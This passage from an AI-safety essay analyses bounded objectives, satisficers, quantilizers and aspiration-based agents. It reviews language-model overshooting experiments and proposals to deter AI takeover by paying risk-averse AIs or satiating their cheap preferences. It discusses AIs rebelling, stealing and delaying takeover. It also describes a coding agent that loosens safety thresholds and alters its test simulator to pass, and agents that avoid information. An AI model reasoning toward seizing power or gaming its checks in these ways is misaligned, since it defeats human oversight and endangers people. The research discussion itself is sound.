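This proposal depends on the room being secure and on the agent optimizing only for reward it receives before the door opens. If the agent also optimizes for later reward, it can use the operator to carry out a plan once the operator leaves the room.

### Discounting future reward

Discounting reduces the value of protecting reward in the distant future but does not eliminate it. Suppose an agent earns 1 on each step, with a 0.1% chance after every step that its reward will stop for good. It can spend 20 steps building a fence that will end this risk once finished. During those steps, it earns nothing and the risk continues.

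| Discount factor | Value without the fence | Value of building the fence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91 | 80 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 961 |
| 0.9999 | 909 | 9,782 |

The agent builds the fence if its discount factor is above about 0.9937. This threshold exists only because building the fence means giving up 20 steps of reward. If the agent could keep collecting reward while it built, and effort carried no penalty, the fence would be worthwhile at every discount factor above zero. Discounting can therefore deter the agent only if building has some drawback, as with checking in the paperclip example.

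The effect of a discount factor also depends on how long each step lasts. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value. Those 100 steps take less than two minutes if each lasts a second, but more than three months if each lasts a day. The same discount factor could therefore make one agent safely short-sighted and let another plan months ahead.

### How much a designer would have to specify

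Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer must convey about the true goal before a very capable agent can safely optimise a proxy for it. Their theorems assume that the true reward lies between −1 and 1. The proxy can be unbounded, but it must rank some outcome highest, another second, and so on, with ties allowed. A pass/fail reward meets this condition, as does the capped version of any proxy that meets it, so the theorems apply to bounded proxies too.

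Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the goal. A robot with an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward when an agent knows the environment and maximises a reward function unrelated to the goal. They expect V̄ to be much lower than V₀, because a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to satisfy an arbitrary function. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

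To reach V†, the proxy must satisfy

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

where I is the information the proxy carries about the true reward, in bits, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline. D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events with the given probabilities. The term p measures attainability. For each outcome, one takes the best chance a capable agent would have of bringing it about and averages it over the possible environments. The largest of these averages is p. If p is very small, the proxy has to identify many acceptable outcomes, because the agent may be unable to reach any particular one.

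The bound varies widely with these quantities. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is not much for a modern dataset. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure because they suppose that specifying one safe outcome may take terabytes and that the designer may need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. Both figures are rough illustrations, so we can't tell from the theorem how difficult the task would be in practice.

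When a cap is fixed in advance, the capped proxy is calculated from the original proxy alone, so it cannot carry more information about the true reward than the original does. If the original carries too little information to meet the bound, capping it will not help.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. This reward has a natural maximum, reached when there are no outages and the software passes every test. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to prevent these shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. These changes could lead to a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there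 are too many possible failures to list in advance.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar outcomes. Which outcomes the agent can attain must also be unrelated to which outcomes are good. A second theorem allows outcomes within a group to share the same reward, but the rewards of different groups must still be independent. The model also breaks ties by a fixed order, and reward depends only on outcomes. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that prefers the least effort, unless the outcome includes a record of its effort.

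These results support the view that a bound does not make an objective safe. They are not evidence that an agent would keep checking its work, because the agent in the model already knows its environment and the harm comes from a poorly specified goal. The two problems can still occur together, since altering the simulator may be the most reliable way to pass its tests.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities can help. They add a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies. If some of those policies can turn out better than others, then however little information the designer can convey, some combination of proxy and penalty strength lets the agent do better than V₀. The improvement may be small, and the theorem does not show how to choose the penalty strength. Marklund and colleagues see more promise in agents that keep learning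 what the designer wants while they work, for example by asking about outcomes they are unsure of. The theorems apply only to objectives fixed beforehand, so whether such learning would prevent catastrophe is still open.

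## Agents that stop at good enough

An agent that maximises a capped utility can always look for a little more certainty that it has succeeded. A satisficer has no incentive to do this, because it accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set target. This moves the cap from utility to expected utility, which brings back a different problem.

### Capping the expectation

Armstrong's example in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* is an agent that values every paperclip equally and has a target of 9. Once it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips, its expected number is 9, so it has met its target and can stop. An agent that maximises utility capped at 9 would keep going, because it counts ten paperclips as 9. A 90% chance of having them is worth 8.1, and raising the chance to 99% adds 0.81.

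The satisficer needs E[U] ≥ c, while the other agent maximises E[min(U, c)]. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that the satisficer would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10.

| Option | Expected paperclips | Satisficer with a target of 9 | Value if utility is capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine for certain | 9 | Accepts | 9 |
| Ten with probability 0.9 | 9 | Accepts | 8.1 |
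| Ten with probability 0.99 | 9.9 | Accepts | 8.91 |
| 10¹⁰¹ with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10 | Accepts | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The satisficer is indifferent between all four options, so it tolerates doubt but also accepts long shots. The agent with capped utility refuses long shots but keeps pursuing certainty.

A designer might try to rule out the long shot by requiring expected utility to stay above the target from then on. According to the discussion of the post, this backfires because bad news could lower the agent's expectation. Once the agent had reached the target, it might blind itself or switch itself off to keep news from arriving.

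### Too many acceptable options

A target determines which options are acceptable but not which of them the agent takes. If the warehouse robot needs an expected return of 3, it may go to the near shelf or the far one. It may also fetch three parcels from the near shelf and then dismantle the shelf, which also meets the target. Armstrong objects that this leaves a satisficer's behaviour undefined. The definition doesn't require the agent to do only the minimum necessary, though people tend to imagine that it will.

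Agents with capped rewards need a tie-breaker only for policies that share the highest capped reward. For a satisficer, every policy at or above the target ties, so more of its behaviour depends on the tie-breaker. One participant in the discussion suggests that the agent should take whichever option satisfies it soonest, which would break the tie but make the agent maximise speed.

A target also fails to limit effort when it is hard to reach. If the paperclip agent can never be more than 90% sure of having ten paperclips, a target of 9 makes it behave exactly like a maximiser. In *Defining a proper satisficer*, a commenter argues that a satisficer would use everything it has to stop an opponent working against its goal. The reply is that a good design should avoid this. People who imagine satisficers usually look at what is achievable and how hard it is before they set the threshold, and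 the proposed fix is to automate that step.

### Becoming a maximiser

Armstrong also argues that a satisficer can reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser or building one. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so its expected utility is at least as high as a satisficer's, unless others penalise the agent for being a maximiser. If the satisficer's own strategy is complicated and rewriting its code is simple, becoming or building a maximiser may be the easier way to reach the target.

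His 2017 post *Agents that don’t become maximisers* puts this more exactly. Let g(u) be 0 if u is below the target c and 1 otherwise. A satisficer then maximises g(E[U]). Suppose a maximiser prefers policy p to policy q because

E[U | p] > E[U | q]

Since g never falls as its input rises, it follows that

g(E[U | p]) ≥ g(E[U | q])

A satisficer can therefore always accept the maximiser's choice. A maximiser can't always accept the satisficer's, because the strict inequality has become a weak one. With a target of 9, policies worth 9 and 900 both score 1, so the satisficer may take either, but a maximiser must take the one worth 900. This proves that maximising is compatible with satisficing, but not that a satisficer "wants" to become a maximiser, as the title of the 2011 post says.

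A commenter supplied a case in which a satisficer would rewrite itself as a maximiser. Sally the Satisficer has a target of an expected 9 paperclips and takes part in a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. Sally knows she would take the 9, since they meet her target, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and expect 9. Sally can therefore reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximiser before the toss.

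Other participants found two ways around this. First, Sally could choose a complete plan before the toss, including the decision to refuse the 9 paperclips, so she wouldn't need to rewrite herself. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that chooses whole plans would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. This depends on the target. Sally has to act like a maximiser because her target of 9 is the most she can expect, but she could stay as she is if the target were 8.5. The second way is to cap her utility at 9 instead of her expected utility. She then values 9 and 10 paperclips equally and expects a utility of 8.5 whatever she does, so rewriting herself wouldn't increase her expected utility.

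A satisficer might make modest requests, because ambitious plans arouse opposition and could fail. It might also build a machine to gather resources, which could keep gathering them after the satisficer has reached its target. The target permits both behaviours, and the difficulty for a designer is that Armstrong's argument does not establish which is more likely.

### Adding an upper limit

A satisficer is always allowed to do more than the minimum, but a designer can forbid it to do too much. In a 2017 post, Armstrong considers an agent that must keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. This agent must not simply maximise utility when that would raise its expected utility above the upper limit.

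An agent that keeps its expected utility within a set range can behave very unlike a maximiser. In Armstrong's example, three actions give utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent must keep its expected utility between 4 and 6. One action will be removed at random, and the agent decides in advance what to choose from each pair that might remain. Only two of the eight plans that involve no randomness are acceptable. One chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, and the other makes the opposite choice each time. Both average 5. Every plan that ranks the actions consistently averages at most 3.33 or at least 6.67. A maximiser always ranks actions consistently, so this agent cannot reach its goal by becoming a maximiser.

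The upper limit also weakens the argument that residual doubt would drive the agent to gather resources. A commenter worries that the agent would do this to become 99.999% sure of staying in range instead of 99.9%. The reply is that the agent could do so but wouldn't have to. If the range is 0.8 to 1, a 90% chance of a utility of 1 is enough. Doubts about the agent's sensors might reduce that to 89%, which is still in range.

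The limits don't exclude a mixture of an extreme policy and a useless one. A plan with nine chances in a million of making a million paperclips, and otherwise making none, has an expected value of 9. The agent could therefore attempt something drastic, as long as it was deliberately inefficient enough to bring the average within the limits.

An agent with two limits may also avoid information. Suppose it needs to assign a claim a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, already does so, and has a video that would show whether the claim is true. It does better not to watch, because watching would push its probability out of the range. If its probability is 0.3, it might ask an unreliable witness to watch the video and describe it vaguely, hoping the description moves its probability into the range. A commenter suggests limiting the variance of utility as well as its expectation, which would at least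 rule out the plan to make a million paperclips.

### Quantilizers

Another remedy specifies how the agent chooses among good options. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer starts with a trusted base distribution over actions, for example the probability that a person would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and draws an action at random from that fraction.

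Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. A quantilizer takes a with probability γ(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q by utility and 0 if it is not, apart from an adjustment for an action on the boundary. No action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. So if each action does some hidden amount of harm, which can be zero but not negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This holds even if the utility function ranks the most harmful actions highest.

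Suppose one in 10,000 of the actions people take does hidden damage of 1,000 and the rest do none, so imitating people does expected damage of 0.1 per action. Suppose also that the measured utility of people's actions follows a normal distribution. In the worst case, the harmful actions have the highest measured utility.

| Fraction q | Average measured utility, in standard deviations above people's average | Chance of damage in the worst case | Expected cost in the worst case |
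|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 100% | 1,000 |

Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises average utility by about half but makes the worst-case harm ten times as large. When q is as small as the share of harmful actions, the agent may do harm every time without violating the guarantee. A quantilizer is therefore useful mainly where doing somewhat better than people is enough.

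Quantilizing answers both of Armstrong's objections, provided the base distribution is suitable. The random draw determines which acceptable action the agent takes. If people would build a maximiser in only one case in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will do so in at most one case in 100 million. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer that could lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal disease. Because this plan is extremely improbable under the base distribution, the quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it, however highly it scores.

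With a pass/fail reward and q equal to the pass rate, a quantilizer is the reference policy conditioned on passing. A contributor to *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that the KL penalty in language-model training already keeps policies close to a base policy, and considers Taylor's optimality theorem the more important contribution. The theorem shows that no other method offers a better guarantee if a designer knows only that the base policy's expected loss is bounded. The contributor also describes a simpler method that is almost as good, drawing N actions and taking the best, which makes no action more than N times as likely as under the base policy. With ten draws from a normal distribution, the best averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for a quantilizer with q at 0.1.

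*When to use quantilization* gives conditions under which the guarantee holds. It writes true value as U + I, where U is the measured utility and I is whatever the measure leaves out. Suppose I is never positive and averages −k under the base distribution. Then a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of that distribution has an expected true value of at least its expected U minus k/q. A method that always picks one fixed action has no such lower bound, because that action might account for all the hidden loss.

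The guarantee fails if hidden effects can also be good. Suppose 1% of people's actions have a hidden cost of 1,000 and another 1% have a hidden benefit of 1,000, so the average hidden effect is zero. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 might drop all the beneficial actions and make the harmful ones ten times as common, for an average loss of 100. Only imitation keeps a guarantee in this setting. If hidden losses have a known limit, plain optimisation may be better, according to the post. The post leaves open whether any important task meets the conditions for quantilizing.

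MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The factors of 1/q multiply if the agent quantilizes each step separately, so with q at 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become ten billion times as likely. The agent can instead quantilize whole plans, which keeps the factor at 10, but then it gains much less at each step.

The theorem also requires that the base distribution not change in response to the measure. A commenter on the same post compares quantilizing to paying teachers a fixed bonus if their pupils pass a threshold. Good teachers who care about real learning would then have less reason to teach to the test, though weak ones might still do so. The reply is that choosing among existing teachers differs from rewarding teachers who can change their methods. Teachers who can change their methods might all exploit the measure as far as they can, and the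 theorem does not limit that.

### Aspiration-based agents

Quantilizers still rank actions by a single number and take only high-ranking ones. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that has nothing to maximise. The agent tracks one or more measured quantities and aims to bring their expected totals into a target region, called an aspiration set. For example, if the task is to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each, the expected numbers of oranges and apples must add up to ten, and the expected cost must be no more than ten euros.

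The method requires a model of the environment with a finite number of states, known probabilities, and no way to return to an earlier state. Before acting, the agent finds reference policies, one more than the number of quantities, whose expected totals surround a point in the target region. For a single quantity, these can be the policies with the lowest and highest expected totals, and mixing them can produce any expected total in between.

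The agent then repeats the following steps:

1. It freely picks a candidate action, using any rule the designer likes, and picks further candidates that can pull the expected totals towards each of the reference policies.
2. For each candidate, it shifts the target region, and shrinks it if necessary, until the region fits within what the agent can still achieve after that action.
3. It calculates how to randomise among the candidates so that the average stays within the current target, with as much probability as possible on the freely picked action.
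4. It draws an action, observes the result, and adjusts the target again for the new situation.

Suppose an agent's target is an expected total between 9 and 11. After its preferred action it could achieve 12 to 20, so it shifts the target up to 12–14. After a counteracting action it could achieve 0 to 6, so it shifts the target down to 4–6. If it takes the preferred action with a probability of 62.5% and the counteracting one otherwise, the two shifted targets average out to 9–11, as required. If it also halves the width of the shifted targets, to 12–13 and 5–6, it can take its preferred action up to 71% of the time, but the narrower targets leave it less freedom later.

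Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals fall inside the target region if the region contains something achievable and the reference policies are suitable. Once the agent has those policies, preparing an episode takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between states. The time for each decision is proportional to the number of actions. For the simplest target shapes, it also grows with at most the fourth power of the number of quantities. They haven't proved how long the search for reference policies takes, but in tests on random environments, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

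The researchers propose several safety criteria for the action the agent picks freely. One is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. The agent would prefer actions that keep this potential low. Other criteria favour a small variance in the totals or behaviour close to a default policy, such as one learned from people. The researchers advise against minimising any of these fully, since that would give the agent a new objective to over-optimise. They recommend that it choose at random instead, with better-scoring actions more likely.

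A designer can also set targets for probabilities, such as at least a 90% chance of finishing a task and at most a 1% chance of breaking something. The agent then doesn't need to push the chance of success towards 100%. An original target of "at least 9" describes an ordinary satisficer, but as the agent shifts and shrinks the target, later targets can also have an upper limit.

The guarantee applies only to averages, a gap it shares with Armstrong's agent with two limits. The method mixes actions that overshoot with actions that undershoot, so an average between 9 and 11 could come from totals of 0 and 20. Whether the agent behaves moderately in a single episode therefore depends on the criteria for the free choice, and the paper does not test how well those criteria prevent harm. The proofs also assume that the agent's model of the world is correct. For environments too complex to model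 fully, the researchers suggest learning the reference policies by trial and error, and report encouraging preliminary results with a single quantity.

### Language models and upper limits

None of these designs describes how current language models work, but a designer can give a language model a target with an upper limit and see whether it stops there. In the BioBlue experiments by Pihlakas and Kuriakose, the models' overshooting depended on how many levels they had to keep near a target. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini both largely succeeded with one level. The runaway cases came from the task with two levels, even though it consisted of two independent copies of the first task.

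When a level is too high, the right response is to add nothing and wait for it to fall. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both levels within range for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second level until it was 227 units above its target of 100. In another, it began adding 15, 20, 25 and 30 units in successive turns and ended almost 11,000 units above the target. Near the end, it gained 325 points for adding 325 units and lost about 110,000 points for overshooting. The models received these rewards separately, without a total.

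Another simulation set no upper limit on either total, but the reward for adding to a total shrank as that total grew. The models could add ten units per step and lost points if the totals drifted apart. In one run, Claude put all ten units into the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. By then, a unit added to the second total would have earned about seven times as much as one added to the first. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that a hint about the benefit of balancing helped considerably, but some runs still failed. They also found that the models usually did not recover once they switched to pursuing one objective.

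The researchers published selected runs and the raw data but no failure rates, so it is unclear how often this happened. Their paper says the failures emerge "reliably", but a separate post on the project, *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, says models "occasionally" flip into such behaviour.

The cause is also uncertain. The models may tend to maximise, or they may have continued the pattern of their own earlier answers, which they saw at every step. Additions that rise by exactly five each time look more like a continued pattern than a search for reward. In a fourth simulation, where the models harvested a crop that grew back, GPT-4o mini settled into taking 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation, even in the last steps, when the crop was at its maximum. A maximiser would have taken at least 5 units at each of those steps, since taking 5 would not have reduced the crop. The tasks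 do not require memory of earlier steps, so repeating them without the history would help to separate the two explanations.

Larger models did better in a related test of restraint. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), groups of identical models shared a fish stock for twelve simulated months. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the stock alive throughout, while GPT-4o mini and all the Llama and Qwen models failed, typically because they took more than 70% of the fish in the first harvest. The test measures cooperation as well as restraint, and it sets no upper limit on how much a model should seek, so it doesn't show whether larger models would also pass the BioBlue tasks.

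## Whether a bounded objective makes seizing power less attractive

A bound on an agent's utility limits how much it can gain by seizing power. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it has at least $1,000 and 0 otherwise. Its developers promise it $1,000 for doing its job, and it thinks there is a 90% chance they will keep their word. It could instead try to seize the world's resources, with a 60% chance of success, but it would get nothing if it failed. Cooperating has an expected utility of 0.9 and rebelling 0.6, so it cooperates. An agent that valued every dollar equally would rebel unless the developers promised it more than two thirds of everything it could seize.

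Under a hard cap, reward above the cap adds nothing, so the agent chooses between cooperating and seizing power by comparing how likely each is to reach the cap. Even a small difference in likelihood matters to it, as it did to the agent that kept checking its paperclips. The danger therefore depends on whether seizing power would raise or lower the agent's chance of reaching the cap.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

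Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, develops this argument into a proposal for AI companies. Companies would train AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, and pay them for their work. The companies would still try to build AIs that follow instructions, with risk aversion as a failsafe in case an AI turns out misaligned, with goals its developers did not intend. Precedents listed in its references include a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman on AI drives and catastrophic risks, and a 2024 post by Mako Yass on agents with concave (risk-averse) and convex (risk-seeking) utility.

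The proposed utility function is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. This is the squashing curve 1 − exp(−x) from earlier, with x equal to αw. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA.

In the main example, a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success brings an enormous fortune, with a utility of almost exactly 1, and failure leaves the AI with nothing, so rebelling is worth 0.5. The developers offer a payment x for cooperating, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. It prefers to cooperate if

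0.51 × (1 − exp(−αx)) > 0.5

This means that exp(−αx) must be less than 0.01/0.51, or 1/51, so the offer must exceed ln(51)/α. With α at 0.01, Forethought puts the necessary offer at about $394. With α at 0.000001, it is about $3.94 million. More generally, if the AI expects payment with probability p and successful rebellion with probability s, the offer must exceed

(1/α) × ln(p/(p − s))

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Offer needed, α = 0.01 | Offer needed, α = 0.000001 |
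|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | $70 | $703,000 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 | $3.93 million |
| 50.1% | 50% | $622 | $6.22 million |
| 99.9% | 99% | $471 | $4.71 million |
| 50% | 50% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

The offer grows slowly as the two probabilities approach each other, so even a small advantage in credibility keeps it low. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day, and $3.94 million about $1,000 a day. Forethought recommends paying much more than the minimum, partly because developers may misjudge how risk-averse the AI is or how much it trusts them. It also recommends paying each running copy of a model separately, since a copy may not care about money that goes to the others.

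An AI with this utility function does not become more willing to take risks as it gets richer, whereas under a hard cap the agent's choices depend on how much it already has. Adding a fixed sum w₀ to every outcome multiplies every exp(−αw) by exp(−αw₀), which leaves the order of the options unchanged. This also means that money the AI is sure to keep does nothing to discourage a rebellion. Only money it would lose by rebelling can do that, so the developers have to make some of its money depend on its not rebelling.

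Repetition doesn't change the AI's choices either. Many risk-averse agents would reject a favourable bet once but accept a hundred independent copies of it, because the wins and losses tend to average out. A CARA agent values a hundred copies at exactly a hundred times the value of one, so if it rejects one, it also rejects the hundred. Forethought takes this as evidence that a sophisticated AI would not abandon these preferences after reasoning about them, even though they look strange to people.

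Developers could also use the payments to buy useful work. Suppose a research task would lower a misaligned AI's chance of successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand almost 2% of the universe for doing the task properly, but one with α at 0.01 would do it for $1.99. If nobody can judge the work yet, the developers can promise to pay later. In Forethought's example, the AI believes that good work would end its chances of rebelling, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that the developers will pay in five years. The developers would then need to promise about $633.

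### Where the offers stop working

No payment is large enough to make the AI cooperate if it thinks a rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as the developers are to pay. The utility of the payment cannot exceed 1, so cooperating is worth at most p, the probability that the developers pay, and rebelling is worth almost exactly s, the probability that the rebellion succeeds. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs may reach this point, but it expects less powerful AIs to come first and hopes that these will reveal any misalignment and help align their successors.

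But an AI that cooperates now can still rebel later. If its chances of success are rising, it can collect its wages and wait until rebellion is the safer choice. The payments may then delay a takeover attempt until people are less able to stop it. The proposal is therefore most valuable if people use the delay well, and it gives an AI that expects to become much stronger no reason to give up its plans.

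Making AIs more risk-averse does not solve this problem, and it creates another. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or give up that payment and try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α at 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. With α at 0.1, the first $10 provides most of the possible utility, so stealing rises to 0.63 while cooperating is only 0.51. The AI switches to stealing when α reaches about 0.07. A very low cap has the same effect, because a small, safe theft then gives as much utility as the payment. If the AI could steal without risking the payment, it would have a reason to steal at any α.

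Outsiders could also offer the AI money. Forethought argues that they would find it hard to outbid a trusted employer, because an AI that thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay it $394 will reject a 50% chance of the whole universe from someone else. This protection depends entirely on the AI trusting its developers more than the outsider, so an outsider it trusted more could win it over for just as little money.

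Forethought rejects a cheaper version of the proposal, in which the AI earns points instead of money. An AI might learn to value each extra point less while still wanting as many paperclips as possible, and it could rebel to get them. Capping the reward in training has the same problem because a bounded reward does not guarantee that the trained agent's own desires are bounded. Money and computing power can be used to get paperclips or almost anything else, so Forethought conjectures that training an AI to be risk-averse about them would also shape whatever it ultimately wants.

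### Taking over to be safe

A risk-averse AI might seek power for safety rather than wealth. People could switch it off, change its goals or destroy what it has made, and an AI in control of the world could prevent all of this. The concern is serious because the proposed utility function has no lower limit. With α at 0.01, a $2,000 debt has a utility of about −485 million, while no amount of money has a utility above 1.

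Forethought illustrates the problem with an AI that values the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones the way the other AIs value dollars. This AI would give up a near-certain gain of blue paperclips, however large, to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

Suppose there is an independent 20% chance of a catastrophe that produces 2,000 red paperclips, and only a successful rebellion can prevent it. As before, rebellion succeeds half the time, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that the developers will pay enough for 394 blue paperclips.

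| Choice | Catastrophe with no payment | Catastrophe with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel | 10% | 0% |
| Cooperate | 9.8% | 10.2% |

The AI cooperates even though doing so doubles the chance of a catastrophe, because 394 blue paperclips multiply the enormous loss by exp(−3.94), which removes about 98% of it. The AI therefore cares almost as much about reducing the loss from a catastrophe as about preventing one, and cooperating slightly lowers the chance of a catastrophe in which the loss is not reduced.

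This answer works less well when the danger comes from people. The example assumes that the catastrophe is independent of whether the AI gets paid, but people who turned against an AI would probably also stop paying it. If the AI expected no payment in any of those cases, cooperating would leave a 20% chance of a catastrophe with no payment to soften it, while rebelling would leave a 10% chance, so no offer would be large enough to make cooperating more attractive. But a failed rebellion might provoke the treatment the AI fears, which would be a reason not to rebel. Which option the AI prefers depends on how it expects people to behave in the worst cases, and a general argument about risk aversion can't determine that.

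Forethought argues that an AI will obey an instruction that raises the risk of catastrophe only if it is likely to receive and spend its payment even when the catastrophe happens. With a 50% chance of doing so, it will tolerate about a doubling of the risk. It needs a 90% chance to tolerate a tenfold increase and a 99.9% chance to tolerate a thousandfold one. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints. Such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of a worse fate.

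An AI that spends its wages on paperclips affects the world in ways it can't foresee, whereas an AI that had taken over could control the results. Forethought calculates that, if a successful rebellion is worth 1,000 paperclips, this difference raises the payment needed for the AI to cooperate only from 392.95 paperclips to 393.18, however large the random effects are. The calculation assumes that the random effects are the same whether the AI cooperates with payment, cooperates without payment or rebels unsuccessfully.

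### Satisfying preferences an AI already has

A developer might not need to train new preferences into an AI if its unintended ones are already easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 Redwood Research post by Alex Mallen, gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to score its work highly. The developers can easily give it a high score, but if it can get one only by cheating or hiding its mistakes, they have given it a reason to work against them. Mallen compares this desire with hunger, which can drive people to steal when they don't have enough to eat but is otherwise harmless.

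The procedure for finding the right payment has five steps:

1. The developers pick a task like those the AI will do in use.
2. They fix a neutral outcome for an AI that they catch misbehaving, such as the average score from recent training.
3. They choose how fully to satisfy the AI, for example at a level of 0.99.
4. They look for a payment that the AI values as much as a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise.
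5. They repeat this for other tasks, and then give the AI the appropriate payment whenever it appears to cooperate, with an optional bonus for good work.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the AI values each score in proportion to its size, and the neutral outcome scores 0.6. A 99% chance of scoring 1 and a 1% chance of scoring 0.6 give an expected score of 0.996, so the developers would guarantee the AI a score of 0.996.

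If all the AI's unintended preferences are cheap to satisfy, it has no reason to attempt a takeover as long as

chance of success < 0.99 × chance that the developers keep their promise

An AI that thinks the developers have an 80% chance of keeping their promise would therefore cooperate unless its chance of taking over was above about 79%. Forethought's condition has the same form, with the utility of the payment in place of 0.99. A payment of $394 has a utility of 0.98 when α is 0.01. Both proposals therefore fail against an AI that is nearly certain to succeed in taking over, and Redwood Research says that satiation is not a solution for AIs vastly more powerful than people.

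Satiation might improve work that people find hard to check. An AI that wants to help but also wants a high score may produce safety research that only looks good. If a high score were almost guaranteed, the AI's wish to help could influence its work more. Redwood Research compares this with inoculation prompting and suggests that developers might drop the performance bonus for such tasks, so that the AI doesn't have to think about how they will grade its work.

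An AI with little left to gain may also put in less effort. If the prospect of a high score made it try again after ten failed tests, it might now stop early. Further training could restore its effort, but might also change its preferences so that the old reward no longer satisfied it. Redwood Research acknowledges that this trade-off may be fundamental, because an AI that tries hard to do better must care about what it still has to gain.

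The more dangerous possibility is that satisfying an AI's modest desires gives its ambitious ones more influence over its behaviour. If 90% of its motivation takes few resources to satisfy and the other 10% is a desire for long-term power, satiation could leave its behaviour driven largely by the desire for power. The AI would still be unusually reluctant to get caught, since it would lose what developers provide to satisfy it. Developers would need evidence that almost all of its unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy, which is much harder to obtain than evidence that some of them do.

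Finding the preferences is difficult too. An AI may not trust the offer, or may hide a desire it expects its developers to disapprove of. Mallen tried a version of the procedure twice with Claude Opus 4.6, and the model generally denied having preferences of its own. Two conversations cannot show whether this was true. The procedure also works only for desires developers can satisfy task by task. If a model wants its developers to store its weights permanently, they can't honestly vary the offer from one experiment to the next.

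### Golden handcuffs

An agent may also avoid seizing power because it already expects high rewards and treats unfamiliar plans as risky. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) design an agent whose true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but which considers rewards as low as −L possible, where L is a large number. Once the agent has learned to expect rewards near 1, it estimates that a new plan could raise its reward only slightly but might lower it to −L.

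Suppose the agent's usual behaviour earns an average of 0.9 per step. A new plan would earn 1 on every step if it works, but the agent puts the chance that it leads to −L forever at ε. The plan is then worth

1 − ε(L + 1)

If L is 1,000, the agent rejects the plan if ε is above about 0.01%. If the worst possible reward were 0, it would reject the plan only if ε were above 10%. Squeezing the true rewards into the top thousandth of the range that the agent considers possible has the same effect as setting L to 1,000.

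The agent is a version of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design. It normally takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, but sometimes hands control to a mentor, which can be a person or an AI policy that the designer trusts. If the agent's own expected value, scaled to an average per step, falls to −1 or below, a mentor acts for one step. The agent also hands over control at random to learn from the mentors. It does this at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor stays in control for ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor.

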